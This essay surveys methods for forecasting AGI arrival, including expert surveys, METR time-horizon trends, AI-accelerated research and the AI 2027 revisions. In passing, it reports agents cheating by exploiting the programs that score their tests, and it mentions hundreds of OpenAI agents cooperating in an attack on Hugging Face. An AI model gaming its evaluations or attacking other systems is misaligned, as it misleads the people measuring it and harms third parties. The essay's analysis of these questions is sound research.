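Suppose half the members of a panel are sure that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and the other half are sure that it will arrive between 2065 and 2075. The panel's average probability that AGI will have arrived reaches 50% by the end of 2032 and stays there until 2065, when it starts rising again. Any year in between could serve as the median, and a report might well give the midpoint, about 2049, even though no one on the panel thinks AGI could arrive that year.

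The panel's median date is also sensitive to a single member changing their mind. The averaged curve passes 50% in 2032 if one member moves from the late half to the early half, and in 2065 if one moves the other way.

Adamczewski found that experts' answers about occupations split roughly into two camps. For 2080 and 2100, the fitted curves give one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near 100%. The answers about tasks are skewed but do not split this way. The choice between mean and median matters most when opinion is so divided. The mean gives more weight to a minority with extreme views, so it tends to produce higher chances of both early arrival and a very long wait. With the mean and the original gamma curves, the chance that machines can do every occupation does not reach 80% until 2843.

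More sophisticated ways of combining probabilities can give very different answers. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second forecaster says 0.1% instead, the mean is still about 5%, even though that person thinks the event is ten times less likely. Averaging the odds geometrically (multiplying the two odds and taking the square root) gives about 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. This method gives the sceptic's forecast more influence, but it doesn't work on this survey because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single answer of 0% makes the whole result zero.

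Adamczewski prefers reporting the spread of opinion to arguing about its centre. In his combined analysis, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities between 1% and 60% that machines would be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048. Differences in how the questions were worded explain only some of that spread. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked all its experts the same question about AI and the Millennium Prize problems. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance of success by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

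Researchers may not realise how far apart their predictions are. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, and only 10% said "a lot".

### Asking experts what other experts will say

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. In April and May 2026, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave such agreement an 80% chance, but the superforecasters' median date was 2047. In the institute's 2022 tournament, which used a different definition of AGI and had different participants, the superforecasters' median date was 14 years later than the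 experts'.

Forecasting a vote avoids the need for an agreed test of AGI. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra shows that people may never agree on one, whereas anyone can count how many panellists think AGI exists. But panellists then have to predict when their colleagues will accept that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, and expects colleagues to take five years to accept it, should answer 2045. The panel's dates are therefore probably somewhat later than the dates on which its members expect AGI.

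The institute made a worse mistake with another question of this kind. It described a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and asked panellists what share of the panel would say it most closely matched reality. The average expert answered 23%, which the institute reported as the scenario's probability. A reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, and a writer known as titotal published a detailed account of the error.

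An election illustrates the objection. A forecast that a candidate will receive 23% of the vote implies almost certain defeat, not a 23% chance of victory. Similarly, an average answer of 23% could mean that the experts expected 23% of people to call progress rapid whatever happened, or that they saw a 23% chance of progress so fast that everybody would call it rapid. It is impossible to tell from the answers which of these very different beliefs about AI the experts held. The institute accepted the criticism and rewrote the passage to say that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress matches the scenario.

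The AGI question does not have this problem because panellists gave the probability that a majority would agree, which will either happen or not.

Another answer from the same survey shows how much the 2050 date depends on a strict definition. The institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale from minor inventions to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI would rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank higher, or 35% in total. Yet the panel's median forecasts imply only about a 20% chance that the panel will have recognised AGI by 2039. Averages and medians are not exactly comparable, but many experts evidently think that AI could transform society before it outperforms excellent professionals in every desk job.

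### Two definitions on one website

Metaculus allows a more direct comparison of definitions because much the same people answer its two AGI questions. In July 2026, the median date for "weakly general AI" was about four years earlier than the one for the "first general AI system". Weakly general AI has to pass exams and explore an Atari game, and the first general AI system must also direct a robot to assemble a model car. Not everybody answers both questions, so a little of the difference may come from who took part.

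The four-year gap between the Metaculus dates is surprisingly small, given that the two systems would have plainly different abilities. The dates for "every task" and "every occupation" were 69 years apart, even though the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. The Metaculus gap is probably small because forecasters there expect both milestones fairly soon. For someone who expects slow progress, adding a robot to the definition could push the date back by decades.

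### Who answers and who declines

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey. In the 2024 round, 2,052 of 19,874 (10%) did, before AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. If those who decline hold different views from those who answer, the results will be wrong however large the sample.

In a discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated how much uneven response rates could skew the results. About 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. He calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, the true share might be 20%. The same reasoning applies to dates. If researchers who expect high-level machine intelligence before 2047 were three times as likely to respond as those who expect it later, the half of the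 sample with early dates would represent only a quarter of the field.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives several reasons to think the bias is much smaller. The group pays respondents $50 and sends many reminders to give people without strong opinions a reason to reply. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the final page. The invitation does not mention risk, and people who had barely thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of the risk of catastrophe as everyone else. A comparable survey by another team had a response rate of only 4%.

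These are good answers to the charge that worried people inflate the risk estimates, but they work less well for dates. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress", which doesn't reveal any interest in extinction but could still attract people who expect a lot of progress.

The differences that AI Impacts has measured or suspects would instead make the survey's dates too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Correcting for this would bring the average date forward by only about a year, even if half of the people invited had studied in Asia. The shortage of respondents from the leading AI companies may matter more. Portfolio reports that the survey probably includes too few of their staff, because those companies now publish less at the conferences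 from which AI Impacts draws its list. If these staff are as optimistic as their employers, a representative survey would give earlier dates.

In a smaller poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a much lower standard than HLMI. Just over half of the researchers thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 of the 103 believed both that a breakthrough was necessary and that AGI already existed or would within five years. They may expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened, but the poll is too small to show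 which.

### What people gain from an early or late date

Early dates help company leaders attract investors, customers and staff. University researchers have had more reason to be cautious. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes how the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for overpromising, left academics reluctant to speculate about the future. It adds that some now readily say AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, but seem to live as they did before.

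People who work on the dangers of AI have a different reason to favour early dates, since a disaster expected next year gets more attention than one expected in 2070. In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote that the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be "happening in 2027 after all". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that he belongs to a small community whose members have recently moved their worst fears from about a decade away to the next few years. Members of such a community influence one another, so ten similar forecasts from it are weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Still, Kokotajlo is also risking his reputation, because everyone will be able to check his forecast at the end of 2027, while someone who names 2070 will probably have retired before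 their forecast can be checked.

A forecaster with an incentive to favor a certain date may still be right, and company staff and their critics may also disagree because they have seen different evidence. Four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic withheld the most important evidence from their published report, saying it was proprietary. Anthropic's staff can use that evidence when they choose a date, but most of the researchers who answer surveys don't have access to it.

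### Why ask at all?

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, concedes that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable. According to AI Impacts, their answers differ so widely that most experts must be badly wrong individually, though their combined judgement could still be good. Grace defends using the predictions on the grounds that governments have to guess when powerful systems will arrive, whether they regulate AI quickly or wait. She argues that the open guesses of thousands of informed people are usually better than the unstated guess of one official.

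The surveys are more useful for measuring change than for choosing a year. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical since 2016, so the effects of wording should be similar in every round. Over that time, the forecast wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Changes in who responds could explain part of the fall, but the forecast date for all occupations becoming automatable also moved 66 years earlier between the 2022 and 2024 rounds.

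## Can measured trends give a date?

Instead of surveying opinions, some forecasters measure how fast AI's abilities are improving and extend the trend to estimate when AI will reach a given level. The best-known trend is METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete. The estimated date depends heavily on which years the forecaster measures and on what the tests leave out.

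### How METR measures a time horizon

AI models soon score close to 100% on a test, so researchers write a harder one, and nobody can compare scores on the two. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR avoided this problem in 2025 by rating every task by the time it takes a human expert. METR pooled three sets of tasks. The shortest tasks are 66 software chores that take one to 30 seconds, and the longest are research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. A one-hour task counts as harder than a one-minute task, whichever set it comes from.

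A model attempts the tasks, and its success becomes less likely as they get longer, so METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. With a 12-hour horizon, METR would expect the model to complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, though the model may finish them far sooner.

The newsletter Understanding AI lists some of the results. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached four minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, twice the horizon of the leading model two months earlier.

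### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, two steps give a date:

- doublings needed = log₂(target ÷ present horizon)
- time needed = doublings needed × doubling time

Suppose the target is a task that takes a person a full work-year, or 2,000 hours. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon must grow 167-fold, or 7.4 doublings. In January 2026 METR gave three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts: 89 days since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and 196 days since 2019. The table starts from February 2026 and includes a harder target of three work-years.

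| Doubling time | One work-year (7.4 doublings) | Three work-years (9.0 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.8 years: late 2027 | 2.2 years: spring 2028 |
| 131 days | 2.6 years: autumn 2028 | 3.2 years: spring 2029 |
| 196 days | 4.0 years: early 2030 | 4.8 years: late 2030 |

Tripling the target adds only 1.6 doublings, or five to ten months. Changing the trend's starting year matters much more, moving the projected date for the one-year target by over two years. The trend since 2024 best reflects how companies now train models, but it is based on a short period that may have been unusual.

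*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR has since extended its tests. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a work-week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. An increase from 12 hours in February to 40 in early September is 1.7 doublings, or one every 121 days. The 89-day trend would have given 62 hours by then, and the 131-day trend 36. Going from 40 hours to a work-year would take another 5.6 doublings, which at 3.6 months each would be complete in the spring of 2028. The two sets of tasks differ, so this is only a rough check.

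The trend has lasted longer than some people expected. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written when horizons were growing about tenfold a year, gave a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as its best guess. A doubling time of 3.6 months still means growth of about tenfold a year.

### What the line leaves out

A 50% success rate is a low standard for work that nobody checks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The first horizon is nearly 11 times the second, a difference of 3.4 doublings. A forecaster who requires 80% success must therefore predict a date ten months later at the fastest doubling time and nearly two years later at the slowest.

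METR also had few long tasks. Its upper estimate for Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, which it attributed to limited test data. By the spring of 2026 it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached "at least" 16 hours. The November tests include much longer tasks, but METR has had to estimate how long people would need for them, and any error in those estimates causes an error in the horizon.

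Cheating can also inflate a measured horizon, because an agent can sometimes pass a test by exploiting the program that scores it instead of doing the work. If a model passes half of its 12-hour tasks but cheats on one in six of those passes, it has honestly solved only 42% of the tasks, and its horizon is shorter than 12 hours. Scoring errors can also make agents look less capable than they are. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, researchers in January 2026 found agents losing marks for aiming at a score threshold that their instructions had told them to reach.

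The largest gap is between well-defined tasks and ordinary work. METR's original tasks have clear goals, and a program can usually check the answer. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are especially easy to check than on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of four. On randomly chosen jobs inside AI companies, the horizon looked only a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. The same model's horizon could therefore be about 50 times longer on one kind of programming than on another.

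METR's November update added tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A company can train a model intensively on tasks that a computer can mark, but it's much harder to train one to choose a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

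Even a perfect measurement would not give a date for AGI, because nobody knows which horizon, if any, amounts to it. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project doubted that any finite horizon corresponds even to its own narrower milestone, the automated coder.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Extending a steady trend assumes that whatever drives progress will keep growing as it has. But AI now writes code and runs experiments for the companies that build it. Better AI could speed up research, which would produce better AI sooner, in a loop called recursive self-improvement. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, writing for METR in July 2026, discuss whether the loop could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

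In a simple model, the answer depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research ever done doubles. AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling the efficiency of its software lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. Good ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one, but twice as many researchers are available to do it.

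- If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes 1.59 times as much research and therefore 0.79 times as long. If the first takes 12 months, the next take 9.5 and 7.6. On paper, infinitely many doublings fit into less than five years.
- If *r* is 1, every doubling takes 12 months.
- If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research and 1.35 times as long. The next ones take 16 and 22 months, so progress continues but the acceleration fades.

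Experiments also limit the real loop, because researchers must test ideas by training models, which takes chips and time. If programming fills half of a project and waiting for experiments fills the other half, instant programming would only double the pace. A company must also train a new model before it can benefit from most software improvements. The AI Futures Project added that delay to its model in August 2026, which lowered the model's estimated probability of very fast takeoffs.

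The AI Futures Model therefore represents programming separately from "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. A researcher with better taste learns more from the same chips, so AI with excellent taste could partly make up for the shortage of computing power. In this model, whether progress compounds after AI takes over programming depends largely on whether AI's taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. Evidence on AI's taste is mixed. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, though on tasks with checkable answers. METR's staff found no use for the tests that AI designed for them, but designing tests is only one kind of research.

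An earlier model from the same group, published with its *AI 2027* scenario, shows how much the shape of a curve can matter. One version made each doubling of the time horizon take 10% less time than the last. If the first takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months (4 ÷ 0.1), and the horizon becomes infinite. The writer titotal, who spotted the error in the Forecasting Research Institute's probabilities, objected that the starting horizon then hardly affects the date, since even an absurdly short one becomes infinite at the same time. He also found that such a curve fitted METR's past measurements poorly. The forecasters made the doublings speed up because a person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so long doublings might require fewer new skills than short ones, but this doesn't explain why the figure should be 10%. Eli Lifland now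 thinks his own 2030 median for a "superhuman coder" looks better than the model's date of December 2028.

### How much is AI speeding up research already?

Estimates of the speed-up from AI rose through 2026. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times by spring. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From that figure, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output (Kwa 2026). He assumed that each line of code was as useful and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed.

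The most detailed evidence comes from METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Some of the evidence remains secret. METR had access to test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in which Zvi quotes METR.

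METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI.

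However, the 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and drops to 1.4 when every developer's models are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic may therefore have been partly catching up with its rivals. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Both problems would make the acceleration look bigger than it is.

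Anthropic's employees give much higher numbers. Those using its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Staff gave them quickly in informal polls, and making programmers 12 times as productive doesn't make the whole company 12 times faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

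METR saw no significant bottleneck in ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders cannot check the part of the report that matters most for predicting whether the acceleration will continue.

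OpenAI's figures show an acceleration of 17%, much less than a doubling. Its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the same index, against Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. A new training method can also speed up progress without any feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, but attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

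### The revisions of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, described a takeoff from fully automated programming to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within the year 2027. Many readers took the title as a prediction. The group later added a note that 2027 had been its most likely year for AGI and that its members' medians were somewhat later. The most likely year comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

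The group has since changed both its milestone and its dates. An automated coder could replace a company's programmers, and a superhuman coder is similar but somewhat stronger. A superhuman AI researcher is harder still to achieve, because it must be good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

| Published | Milestone | Median forecast |
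|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland: 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: about the end of 2028; Lifland: about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Both: 2027 |

In December 2025, Lifland moved his date later even though the milestone had become slightly easier. In February 2026, the group checked its scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which would delay the takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, with more data, they put the pace at about 75%.

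*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why its forecasts moved earlier again in April. New models had kept to the fast trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, this second change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier. The new horizon requirement is a personal judgement, but the model uses it in the same way as its other inputs.

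By August the group preferred a different trend, coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The simple version of the forecast assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. METR's experiment had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would add about a year to the forecast.

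Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about 80% of the acceleration METR measured. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%. A 1.7-fold gain in progress is a bigger change than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity. If progress depended equally on labour and computing power, for example, staff would have to become 2.9 times as productive to achieve that gain without more computing power.

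All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Extending their simple trends gives dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulations in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median is later if the simulations are also restricted to those with a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, because progress in those simulations accelerates more slowly than in most of the others.

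The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods draw on data from one company and the forecasters say that METR's report influenced them more than anything else. If the true acceleration is 1.3 times, which METR considers possible, there is much less reason for the revision.

### Who disputes the November forecast

Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at less than 50%, "but not so far under". If there is no deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He mainly objects that people overreacted to METR's report after paying too little attention to what the companies had already disclosed.

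In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam rejects the trends themselves. Using data from real work inside AI companies, he finds that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already adjusts for impossible or ambiguous requests. Horizons inferred from test scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. If performance on real work improved as fast as test scores, it would reach those horizons after five or six doublings, but Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

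OpenAI's published figures support him at 80% success, but less so at 50%. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through each pair of points puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon barely moved, from about 13 minutes to 16. The agents became much better at difficult tasks but still weren't dependable at simple ones. These horizons are rough because each curve is fitted to only two points, and staff may have given the agents different work as they improved.

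A low rate of unaided success is compatible with METR's finding that AI has roughly doubled the pace at Anthropic, because staff there use it mostly as an assistant and can correct its mistakes. It is harder to reconcile with the arrival in 2027 of a superhuman AI researcher, which would have to work without staff to correct it. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of jobs that involved writing code for the systems that run its models.

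Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If so, the loop is weaker than we would infer from METR's 80%, and progress should slow when spending does. But they don't establish how much AI contributed, and METR ruled out faster growth in only one input, training computing power.

OpenAI's researchers say people still supplied most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. One pre-training researcher told the company he was better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure that this would last.

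## Why is the form of AGI unknown?

Nobody knows how many new ideas AGI will need. Larger versions of today's systems might be enough, or AGI might require a method nobody has invented yet. It could be one model or thousands working together, and it could be excellent at some tasks and poor at others. It could also arrive gradually or suddenly. Each possibility would require a developer to isolate and test something different.

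### Is a bigger language model enough?

Today's leading systems are language models, which learn first from text and then from rewards for success at tasks (reinforcement learning). Scaling means doing more of both, with larger models, more data and more computing power. Sarma and colleagues call people "scaling maximalists" if they expect scaling to produce AGI by the early 2030s with only incremental improvements in method. "Paradigm shift advocates" accept today's neural networks as a foundation but think AGI will need substantial new work, which could take until the 2050s or later.

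In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of the researchers who responded thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The question covered all current approaches, not just language models. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that most respondents wanted a large contribution from symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols.

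The survey had 475 participants, about two-thirds of them academics. AAAI (2025) let them choose which topics to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on AI with a physical body, so the 76% may also come from a smaller group. The survey also predates the 2026 results. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, just over half thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. But the two polls asked different people different questions, so the lower share doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

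Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, argues that language models lack a "world model", which predicts how the world will change after an action. A system with a world model could plan by comparing the likely results of several actions and choosing the best. LeCun wants to train such systems on video, audio and sensor data. His design predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every word or pixel. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he treated language models as essentially a dead end. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him calling them "completely useless" for signals such as video and industrial sensor data. He blames this limitation for the lack of household robots and fully self-driving cars. He also has a commercial interest in this view, because AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion for this alternative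 approach.

Gary Marcus argues that scaling is a pattern in past results, like the long run of improvement in computer chips, and that such patterns can end. He also says neural networks often fail on problems unlike those in their training, a point he first made in 1998. In an October 2025 talk reported by R&D World, he cited two disappointing models, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, as signs that scaling was fading.

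Those two examples now look like weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. ARC-AGI-3, the set of games that ARC Prize released in March 2026, gives players no instructions, so they have to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan their moves. Under the same standard conditions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%.

Astra's play also weakens the broadest version of LeCun's argument. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand about the objects and rules in each game, and used them to plan sequences of moves. That looks like a world model, though of a very small world. The model receives the games as text and their rules are fixed, so success at them doesn't address LeCun's point about video and sensors.

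Astra's success also doesn't show that scale was enough, since its developers credit new ideas too. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for tracking moving patrols. A neural network that writes and runs symbolic programs could count as a success for scaling or for the hybrid systems that Marcus recommends. Housework would be a better test of the competing views. LeCun's main argument would fail if a robot run by a scaled-up language model could do unfamiliar chores in a stranger's home. A world-model system that did this first, at a fraction of the cost, would be evidence against the scaling maximalists' view.

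### How much of the ability is in the harness?

ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses and published both sets of scores on the same day. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. The table gives Astra's scores at each setting for how much it reasons before acting.

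| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

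OpenAI had already worked out why memory mattered so much by studying GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. After OpenAI fixed both problems, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

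OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its own products use, which also raise its models' scores. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI has a point, since I would expect a person to do badly too if they forgot their plan after every move.

But a person uses their own memory to play the game, whereas engineers built Astra's. Whichever harness is fairer, a comparison between models has to use the same one for both. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

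### One mind or many?

People often picture AGI as a single mind. *AI 2027* ends with the United States and China agreeing to run one jointly designed AI on special chips. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed an alternative, "comprehensive AI services", in which many services each handle a limited task and the most advanced abilities come from coordinating them.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar idea called "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that have general intelligence only as a group. In its example, four agents produce a financial report. One takes the request and asks a second to find market news and company filings. A third extracts revenue and profit from the filings, a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and the first combines the results. None of the four could produce the report alone. A patchwork might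 also hire people for narrow or physical jobs while the agents set the goals.

The case for a patchwork is mainly economic. The strongest model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and a market for specialised models develops. Greg Brockman of OpenAI argues for a single model, also on economic grounds. He told an interviewer that maintaining very different kinds of model is hard when computing power is scarce, and that OpenAI pulled back from its video generator, Sora, partly for this reason. He expects one model with light adjustments for each use. Marcus prefers specialised models, and his favourite example is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of molecules.

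Brockman discusses the cost of building models, and Tomašev and colleagues mostly discuss the cost of running them, so both could be right. A company could build one model and run thousands of copies with different tools and instructions. Tomašev and colleagues consider this possibility, and expect copies of one model to have fewer conflicting aims than a group of different models.

Better coordination might be enough to make a group of agents much more capable. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which agents can settle into distinct roles once messages between them are clear enough or tasks reach the right agent often enough. No individual agent has to improve, so tests of individual agents would miss the change. More capable agents can sustain more roles, while crude ones can sustain only "a coder and a reviewer,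 not an organization". This result is theoretical. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but that incident doesn't show that real agents have such a threshold.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across a wide range of fields. A fair test would also give a single agent as much computing power as the whole group, because the group might do better only because it uses more of it. Eli Lifland is less sure that the number of AIs matters. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he says that if AIs do what their controllers want, it matters more who the controllers are.

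### Superhuman at mathematics, weak at ordinary work

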